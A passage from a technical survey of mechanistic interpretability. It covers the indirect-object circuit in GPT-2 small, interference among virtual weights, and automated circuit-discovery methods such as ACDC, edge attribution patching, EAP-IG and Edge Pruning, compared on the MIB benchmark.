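The second and third steps are an example of value composition. The first model did much the same with layers 1, 3 and 4. But the elimination also left three further directions in the first model and one in the second, and these helpers turned out to matter:

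| Accuracy | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| All surviving directions | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| Only the four expected directions | 59.4% | 71.9% |

Musat and colleagues think the helpers reduce attention to irrelevant tokens. An analysis that treats each head as a single unit would miss them, because most of them share a head with an expected direction or look like part of an ordinary matching head. Someone looking for the textbook algorithm would have found all four expected parts but failed to explain a third of the first model's accuracy.

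### The indirect-object circuit

Finding a circuit in a language model trained on ordinary text is harder, as nobody knows the algorithm in advance. The best-known early example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand in GPT-2 small for the Mary-and-John task, where the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple method suffices: find the name that appears twice, and output the other one. The 26 heads in the circuit fall into seven groups, shown here with layers counted from 0:

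| Group | Heads | Layers | Works at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0, 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that "John" is repeated, and where |
| Previous-token | 2 | 2, 4 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came before "went" |
| Induction | 4 | 5, 6 | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 7, 8 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
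| Name mover | 3 | 9, 10 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | 10, 11 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | 9–11 | "to" | Varies | Largely replaces the name movers after an ablation |

All three kinds of composition appear in this circuit. The previous-token heads affect the keys of the induction heads. The induction and duplicate-token heads affect the values of the S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). The S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it affects the queries of the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

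Wang and colleagues found these connections by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes everything downstream of a head. Path patching changes only the head's direct effect on a chosen target, such as the name movers' queries. It takes four runs of the model:

1. Run the original sentence and store the activations.
2. Run a version with three unrelated names and store those too.
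3. Run the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the second run and all other heads held at their original outputs. Record what the target now receives.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the target to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

With the logits as the target, Wang and colleagues found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 stood out as helping the right answer. On average, these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.59. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at various names by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then targeted the queries of these heads, called name movers, and found the S-inhibition heads. Next they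 targeted the S-inhibition heads' values, and they continued in this way back to the previous-token heads.

In this circuit, the induction heads' output mainly indicates where the first "John" stood. Ordinarily such heads would copy "went", which would not help here. Wang and colleagues separated this position signal from a second signal that identifies the repeated name by patching the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, whereas reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both gave −3.16, a lead for "John" almost as large as the original lead for "Mary".

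The explanation also led to a successful prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause more errors. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

### Backup heads and other gaps

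To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads in the last three layers had compensated. The negative name movers suppressed the right answer less, and one even began to promote it. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main source of the answer.

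Wang and colleagues named the eight strongest of these the backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four attend to the names in different ways. They suggested that the model learned to compensate for missing components because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this. Because other heads can compensate, ablating a head can badly understate how much it contributes in normal use.

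Backup heads also weaken faithfulness as a test. The full circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came closer, within 0.1 of the model, although it left out more of the mechanism. The full circuit matched the model better than the simpler one when Wang and colleagues removed random heads or whole groups from both circuit and model. But for both circuits, a search for the most damaging removals found sets of heads that made circuit and model differ by up to 3.09. Most of these sets mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not identify what was missing.

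The 87% also depends on the model's MLPs, which the circuit doesn't explain. Wang and colleagues left them all intact. Ablating every MLP after the first layer reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the model could no longer do the task.

### Why finding circuits by hand was slow

Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe the usual procedure as choosing a task with a dataset and a score, choosing which components to consider, and patching to remove the ones that don't matter. The patching alone is a large job, because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair could affect the later one's query, key or value. That makes 28,512 possible connections, not counting positions in the sentence or the MLPs.

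Researchers also had to interpret each finding before they knew where to look next. For the S-inhibition heads alone, they built six sets of altered sentences to separate two signals. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework over about a year, and Wang and colleagues skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time.

The result covered 15 sentence templates with single-token names in one small model. It didn't transfer directly even to GPT-2 medium, the next size up, where some of the heads that most affected the output did not attend to the two names. Algorithms later automated much of the patching, but researchers still had to choose the task and work out what the remaining components do.

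## Why can a circuit not be read directly from the weights?

A patching experiment explains a model's behaviour only on the prompts that a researcher chose. The weights are the same for every input, so a circuit read from them would hold for every input. Reading circuits from the weights worked for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where single neurons represented the relevant features. If features share neurons, researchers have to find the features' directions and then calculate how strongly each feature affects the others. Superposition distorts the results even if the directions are exactly right.

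### Virtual weights

Suppose one layer writes feature i along the direction wᵢ, and a later layer reads feature j along the direction rⱼ. If M is the product of the matrices between them, the virtual weight from i to j is:

rⱼᵀMwᵢ

When the residual stream carries feature i straight from one layer to the other, M drops out and the virtual weight is the dot product of the two directions. Feature i's contribution to feature j is the virtual weight times the strength of feature i. For example, if the virtual weight is 0.5 and feature i has strength 2, feature i adds 1 to feature j's input.

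Now let three features write along the 120-degree directions from the earlier example, and let three later features read along the same directions. The network only needs to pass each feature on, so the intended connections form an identity matrix. The virtual weights are different:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| To feature 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
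| To feature 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The negative entries in this table are interference weights, which serve no purpose and exist only because the directions overlap. Someone who saw only the table would conclude that each feature inhibits the other two. As before, the interference weights cause errors only when more than one feature is active.

The intended connections are easy to spot here because they are twice as large as the others, but in a bigger network they may not stand out. If a million features have random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each later feature has about a million virtual weights with a typical size of 0.03. About 1,600 of these exceed 0.1 in absolute value by chance, so nobody could pick out a real connection of strength 0.1 by its size.

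### Interference in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reused the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They treated it as a circuit that copies each feature to the output, so its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. They trained two networks from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study had found a similar pattern in one-layer language models.

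That study had also found a case where size was no guide. For a latent that detects base64, a way of writing data as text, the connections to plausible tokens overlapped in size with the connections to unrelated ones. To reproduce this, Olah and colleagues trained a network to compute a less trivial function:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

The 128 inputs pass through 16 dimensions to reach 128 outputs. The matrix A divides the features into eight groups of 16 and contains about 10% of the possible connections within each group, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. The intended circuit therefore has about 205 connections, but the trained network has 16,384 virtual weights. Some real connections are weak and the interference weights are spread around zero, so their values overlap, and a threshold low enough to keep the weak connections also keeps some interference.

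The note considers two definitions of interference. The first splits each virtual weight into interference and an ideal part, which is roughly what the network would have learned without the narrow layer. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it alone does not increase the loss.

In the 120-degree example, the definitions agree. Removing the weight from feature 2 to feature 1 improves the reading of feature 1 when both features are active, and makes no difference when only feature 2 is active. The definitions can disagree when a real connection has the wrong strength. Suppose the ideal strength is 0.5. If the observed weight is 0.8, the first definition attributes 0.3 of it to interference. The second counts all of it as real, because removing it would raise the error from 0.3 to 0.5. If the observed weight is 1.2, the second definition counts all of it as interference,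 because removing it would lower the error from 0.7 to 0.5.

The first definition also assumes that the weights for different circuits sum to the network's weights, which Olah and colleagues came to doubt. Suppose two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features, whereas adding a separate weight of 2 for each would give 4.

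Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply, because a dictionary of ten million latents has about 10¹⁴ possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried scores that need less computation, such as how often two features are active together. They call all their results preliminary and say they have low confidence in them.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the second toy model in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but they had to keep the compressing matrix fixed at its starting values to match the original behaviour. They learned a ranking of the virtual weights by keeping only the top k, for many random values of k, and adjusting the ranking to reduce the loss. This ranking identified the useful weights much better than the scores that take less compute. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, which confirms that interference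 does some harm in this network.

### Large connections that are never used

For larger language models, researchers have to estimate virtual weights from learned latents. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) did this for an 18-layer model, using transcoders, which are sparsely active networks that imitate a model's MLPs. One latent promoted the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games.

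They then took 1,000 latents and checked which of their connections joined latents that were active together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined latents that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because the sample may have missed rare texts where those connections matter.

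Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter out such connections by multiplying each virtual weight V by a measure of joint activity. If s and t are the strengths of the earlier and later latents, one version of the score is:

V × average(s × t) / average(t)

A weight of 5 between latents that are never active together scores zero. With this score, many more of the top connections for the game latent made sense. But some tiny virtual weights also received high scores because their latents were often active together. The score also handles inhibition badly. If one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores zero however important it is.

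Studying a narrow set of inputs worked better. Ameisen and colleagues looked at sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible prompts. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable. For example, latents for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed latents that promote answers ending in 5. The resulting circuit covers many prompts, but all of them are addition problems.

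Unfiltered weights can still be informative. *Circuit Insights* (2025) examined a latent that was active on the prompt "The team completed all". A strong connection to it from an earlier latent for the word "all" appeared in both the weights and the circuit for that prompt. But the tokens with the strongest direct connections to the latent were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it.

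### A one-layer transformer in detail

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides the clearest evidence from a trained transformer. In it, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured how individual virtual weights affect predictions. They trained a 2.9-million-parameter model with one layer, four attention heads and 256 residual dimensions on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. The model has none of the rescaling steps found in most transformers, so every path through the residual stream is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP with a 4,096-latent transcoder and kept its error as a separate term so that the output stayed the same.

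The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are 4,096 logits. Writing out all the connections gives about 331 million virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input to logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| Input to latent, directly | 21.0 million |
| Latent to logit | 16.8 million |
| Input to logit, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
| Input to latent, through the four heads | 83.9 million |
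| Input to input, setting attention scores | 104.9 million |

The embedding and unembedding matrices have about 2.1 million entries between them, which determine all 16.8 million direct connections from tokens to logits. Training therefore can't adjust each connection separately, and improving one changes many others.

One result is that the largest direct weight from the token "IN" raises the logit of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it still predicts "E" after "IN", because the other paths add little to the logit of "utions". "E" is not the top token on any single path, but it scores fairly highly on all of them.

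### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change if the weight were absent. For a weight w to a logit, it is:

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

Here s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model assigns to the target token. Suppose a source has strength 1 on one token in a thousand and zero elsewhere. A weight of 3 to a token with probability one in a million then has an effectiveness of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. A weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2 has an effectiveness of 8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 18,000 times as high.

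Helpfulness is the average change in loss when a researcher removes the weight, so a positive value means the weight improves predictions. For a weight w to a logit, with a source at strength 1, the change on a single token is:

- ln(1 − p + pe^(−w)) if the target is the wrong token
- w + ln(1 − p + pe^(−w)) if it is the right one

With w = 3 and p = 0.2, removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.21 when the target is wrong and raises it by 2.79 when the target is right. If p stays at 0.2, the weight lowers the loss on average as long as the target is right more than about 7% of the time. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is positive and its target is never right, so it can only raise the loss. Its effect is very small, because its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

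Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place and left plausible upper-case continuations at the top. Weight size was a better guide in other parts of the model. For example, the largest weights from a latent for Chinese text correctly promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Across the model, however, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.

Some large weights are misleading because their effects cancel out. One latent was active mainly on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. Each position affected the latent both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancelled. The latent detected code mostly through attention, which gave it similar input at line breaks and at other whitespace. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens kept it inactive on those tokens.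 Its direct weight from the line-break token was positive but too small to appear in a list of its largest weights.

Effectiveness doesn't completely separate helpful from harmful weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, those with moderate effectiveness included both, but the most effective weights were all helpful. In each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

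### How much remains after pruning

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the increase in loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats per token. An increase of 0.01 nats means the probability of the right token falls by about 1% on average.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
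| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 99% of the weights left roughly as many as the original model has parameters, but severely damaged its predictions. Better scores may not help much, because many weights seem to be useful. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Some of those values may be noise, but tens of millions of weights have statistically clear benefits.

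Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43% of virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit. That is still about 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. The estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many together could have a different effect.

The remaining density may reflect the choice of units more than the computation itself. Suppose the model has learned that tokens that end words often come before tokens that start them. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this rule takes up a million token-to-token weights, but it needs only one connection if one unit represents "ends a word" and another represents "starts a word". Turner and colleagues think finding better units is more promising than finding better ways to prune. One proposal is to split the weights into components instead of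 connecting learned directions, but they expect similar interference between those components.

### Circuits for one prompt and circuits for all inputs

Interference is much less of a problem when a circuit has to explain only one prompt. In the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the 10 million latents were active on each token. An inactive latent contributes nothing, however large its virtual weights, so a researcher can ignore nearly all possible connections. Active latents still interfere with each other, but the explanation should include that interference because it affects the output on that prompt. Olah and colleagues write that avoiding interference weights was the main reason their team turned to circuits for single prompts.

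Attention also makes a circuit easier to describe for a single prompt than for all inputs. A latent's effect on later positions depends on the attention weights, which change from prompt to prompt. For one prompt, a researcher can fix these weights at their observed values. A description for all inputs would have to explain what determines where each head attends, and the virtual weights between latents in the 18-layer model don't capture this.

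A circuit found for one prompt may not apply to the next, but someone checking a model for safety wants to know how it would behave on inputs nobody has tried. Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that such checks could ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over ordinary text, so a connection can score near zero because its two features never occur together in that text. An unusual or deliberately constructed input could activate both features, and one hypothesis is that interference weights help explain why such inputs can fool neural networks.

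## How do algorithms find the heads and layers behind a behaviour?

A circuit-finding algorithm starts from a graph of the model, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts like those used in activation patching, and a metric. It has to find a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour when every other edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt.

An algorithm can corrupt a single edge because each component reads a sum of earlier outputs from the residual stream. Let zᵤ be the output of component u in the current run and z′ᵤ its output on the corrupted prompt. Set cᵤᵥ to 1 if the edge from u to a later component v is in the circuit, and to 0 otherwise. The input to v is then the sum of this expression over all earlier components u:

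cᵤᵥzᵤ + (1 − cᵤᵥ)z′ᵤ

A common metric is the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's. If the model gives token t probability p(t) and the circuit gives it q(t), the KL divergence is the sum of p(t) × ln(p(t)/q(t)) over all tokens. It is zero when the predictions match. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 1 and the circuit gives "Mary" and "John" 0.5 each, the KL divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

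GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges when each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. These edges have more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets, so every method has to search for a circuit without testing them all.

### ACDC: testing one edge at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), works backwards from the output:

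1. Start with the full graph and list its nodes from output to input.
2. At the first node, take one incoming edge. Corrupt it, along with any edges already deleted, and run the model.
3. If the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. If corrupting an edge raises the divergence to 0.13, ACDC deletes the edge. If corrupting the next edge raises it from 0.13 to 0.20, ACDC keeps that edge. τ limits the increase from each deletion but not the total, so thousands of small increases can add up.

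The best-known test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this greater-than task by hand. ACDC kept 68 of the model's edges, all of which were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues' version of the manual circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC found about a quarter of it.

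That run used a threshold of 0.01585, and changing the threshold changes the circuit. On the Mary-and-John task, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It left out the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. A threshold of 0.00398 kept 443 edges and included some of the negative name movers, but it also added many heads that the manual analysis had not identified.

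### Comparison with subnetwork probing and head importance scores

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted for finding circuits. Subnetwork probing gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1, which blends its clean and corrupted activations. It then adjusts the mask values by gradient descent to match the model's predictions while keeping few components. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring components.

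They measured how well each method separated the edges in a manual circuit from all other edges as its threshold or equivalent setting varied. On this measure, the area under the ROC curve, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Task | Metric during the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | KL divergence | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mary and John | Logit difference | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
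| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

ACDC performed best when it used KL divergence and worst when it used the task's own metric. The 68-edge circuit came from a run that used the probability difference, so it reflects one good setting on a task where ACDC did poorly across the range of thresholds. A search that rewards the task metric can also produce a circuit that scores higher than the full model. On the Mary-and-John task, some small circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

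ACDC's results also depended on the choice of ablation. Conmy and colleagues tested it on two small transformers that Tracr had compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored only 0.68 and 0.20 when it replaced them with activations from corrupted inputs.

Agreement with a manually found circuit is an imperfect test, because the people who found it may have missed edges or included irrelevant ones. Conmy and colleagues therefore also tested the methods on a network in which no circuit for the behaviour should exist. They shuffled the query, key and value matrices of a two-layer model with induction heads so that it could no longer do induction. They then used each method to look for a subgraph of the shuffled network that matched the trained network's predictions.

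All three methods did much worse than on the trained network, as they should. But with zero ablation, subnetwork probing and head importance scores could still reduce the divergence by choosing among the shuffled components. Subnetwork probing could also do this to some extent with corrupted activations. ACDC was less prone to finding circuits that weren't there.

### Redundant inputs and running time

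ACDC can miss components that back each other up. Suppose x and y are both 1 normally and 0 when ablated, and a later component computes their OR:

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

Suppose a model computes x OR y, and both inputs are 1. When ACDC ablates x, the output stays 1 because y is still 1, so ACDC deletes the edge from x. Ablating y then changes the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps the edge from y. The search order determines which of the two equivalent inputs ACDC finds. In a toy transformer with an OR like this, subnetwork probing also found only one of the two heads. Head importance scores found neither, because the gradient is zero when both inputs are 1.

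The main practical problem with ACDC is speed, since it has to run the model for every edge it tests. With 50 sentences and no separate edges for queries, keys and values, the nine-head search took eight minutes on an Nvidia A100 chip. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Atkinson and Prakash attribute ACDC's influence less to the algorithm than to the idea that researchers can automate circuit discovery and test it against known circuits.

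### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with an estimate based on gradients. Let L be the metric and gᵥ its gradient with respect to the input of component v on the clean prompt. The gradient gives the change in L per unit change in each number that v receives. Corrupting the edge from u to v changes v's input by z′ᵤ − zᵤ, so for a small change:

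change in L ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · gᵥ

For instance, if the input changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the estimated change in the metric is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

Running the model on the corrupted prompt gives every z′ᵤ, and running it on the clean prompt gives every zᵤ. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives every gᵥ. Because v's input is a sum, all the edges into v share the same gradient, so scoring each edge takes only a dot product. These two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge on a pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP), as this method is called, averages the scores over the prompt pairs and keeps the k edges with the largest absolute values. The head importance scores in the ACDC comparison use the same estimate for whole components.

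EAP matched the manual circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of patching effects were poor. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. EAP can still be useful if it ranks the important edges highly enough. Syed and colleagues got better results by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

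EAP can't use the KL divergence from the unpatched model as its metric. Before any patch, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradients are all zero and every edge scores zero.

### Integrated gradients

A similar failure occurs when the metric levels off near the clean activation. Suppose the metric is tanh(a), an S-shaped function that flattens out near 1, and a patch changes a from 3 to 0. The true change is:

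tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995

The gradient of tanh(a) is 1 − tanh²(a), which is only 0.0099 at a = 3. EAP therefore estimates a change of −3 × 0.0099, or about −0.03. It would rank the edge as nearly irrelevant, even though the edge accounts for almost the whole metric.

Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two activations. With five evenly spaced points, the example gives:

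| a | Gradient |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.712 |
| 1.2 | 0.305 |
| 1.8 | 0.104 |
| 2.4 | 0.032 |
| 3.0 | 0.010 |

The average is 0.232, so the estimate is −3 × 0.232, or −0.70. With fifty points, the estimate is −0.97, and it approaches the true change as the number of points grows.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP to get EAP-IG. EAP-IG blends the clean and corrupted token embeddings in five proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the resulting gradients at every component. This takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP, regardless of the number of layers. A variant by Marks and colleagues blends the activations inside the model instead, so the number of gradient computations grows with the number of layers. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because the blended inputs have nonzero gradients.

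Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they contained 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, and many of their heads had no input from the rest of the circuit. EAP-IG avoided this by giving that edge a high score. On a task with prompts such as "diamonds, and other", EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness with 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only half that with the same number.

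EAP-IG's estimates correlated with the true patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, more strongly than EAP's did. They also identified the 50 or so most important edges better, though their errors were not consistently smaller. But on the Mary-and-John task with logit difference as the metric, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8.

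Exact patching also has a weakness, because it measures the effect of corrupting each edge only while all the others are intact. On the "diamonds" task, it produced less faithful circuits than EAP-IG with KL divergence. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored well partly because it left out heads that work against the right answer.

### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which optimises the masks for all edges together instead of scoring edges one at a time. During training, each mask cᵤᵥ can take any value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.3, for example, makes an edge carry 30% of its clean activation and 70% of its corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts the masks while the model's own weights stay fixed. The loss combines the KL divergence from the full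 model with a term that pushes the masks towards a target sparsity. At the end, each mask becomes 0 or 1.

Because every component receives its own blend of earlier outputs, the model has to store those outputs separately instead of keeping a single running sum, and this uses a lot of memory. Bhaskar and colleagues also added a mask for each node, which can remove all of the node's outgoing edges at once, because training with edge masks alone had trouble reaching very small circuits.

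They compared three methods on the Mary-and-John task with 30 sentence templates, using circuits that left out about 96.6% of GPT-2 small's edges. All runs used one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | – | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

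Measured by KL divergence, ACDC's circuit matched the model's output less closely than an even guess between the two names would. The comparison favours Edge Pruning, which trains directly on KL divergence, and it did not include EAP-IG. On a simpler version of the task with one template, the three methods had much more similar results. Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the known circuits of two Tracr models.

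Because training can run on many chips at once, Bhaskar and colleagues could use 32 H100 GPUs to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges got 79.25% right, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges got 87.25% right, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, over 1,700 times as many as expected by chance, so the model probably uses much of the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt.

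Learning the masks together lets the method account for interactions between edges. Redundant inputs are still a problem, because the sparsity term rewards dropping one of two edges that do the same job.

### Token positions and relevance

In most of these experiments, an edge covers every position in the prompt. In the Python documentation model, one head does two jobs at different positions, and ACDC's output merged them. Position-aware methods score an edge separately at each position, so they have more edges to search. Conmy and colleagues used separate nodes for several positions to study how GPT-2 small completes "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" with the right pronoun. ACDC found that information about the name passed through an MLP at the position of "is".

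Relevance-based methods trace contributions through the network without using ordinary gradients. One of them, contextual decomposition, doesn't require corrupted prompts. It splits each activation into a relevant part, which comes from a chosen component, and an irrelevant remainder, then passes both through the later layers to find how much of the relevant part reaches the output.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

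These methods are difficult to compare across papers because each paper uses different tasks, circuit sizes and measures. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare them under the same conditions. Its circuit tasks cover the Mary-and-John task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

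MIB evaluates each method at a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and plots faithfulness against size. It then calculates two scores:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better for finding components that help with the task.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better for matching the model, including components that work against the right answer.

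The CPR and CMD give little weight to the small circuits that interest researchers most. If faithfulness is 0 for circuits with less than 10% of the edges and 1 for all larger ones, the CPR is 0.9 and the CMD is 0.1. A method whose circuits have zero faithfulness at every size below 1% of the edges loses only 0.01.

These are some of the CMD scores:

| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 | Mary and John, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
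|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs had the best average across both scores, but no method was best in every case. On the harder science questions, plain EAP had a CMD of 0.18 for Llama, better than the 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG. Methods that choose whole nodes did badly because each node brings in all its outgoing edges. Information flow routes, which involve no patching and keep an edge when one component's output closely resembles the next one's input, also did poorly. The learned masks came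 from uniform gradient sampling, and the benchmark's original comparison did not include ACDC or Edge Pruning.

Exact patching did surprisingly poorly on Qwen, given that EAP is supposed to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also trained a model with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task. On that model, EAP-IG with blended activations scored 0.81 at separating the circuit's edges from others, while exact patching scored 0.28, where 0.5 is chance.

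### Later tests on the same benchmark

Three teams submitted eight methods to a 2025 competition on MIB (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The improvements came mostly from combining or refining existing scores.

Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. This combination had a CMD of 0.04 on multiple-choice questions in Qwen, compared with 0.05 for the best earlier method. It also had a higher CPR on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2, at 2.43 compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Since faithfulness can exceed 1, a CPR above 1 doesn't show that the circuits describe the model more accurately.

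Nikankin and colleagues noticed that some edges seemed to help with the task in one sample of prompts and hurt in another, so they recalculated the scores on many resampled datasets and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful edges and chose the edges by solving an optimisation problem rather than greedily. Their CMDs on the Mary-and-John task were between 0.01 and 0.04 for all four models. But for Llama on the multiple-choice questions, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

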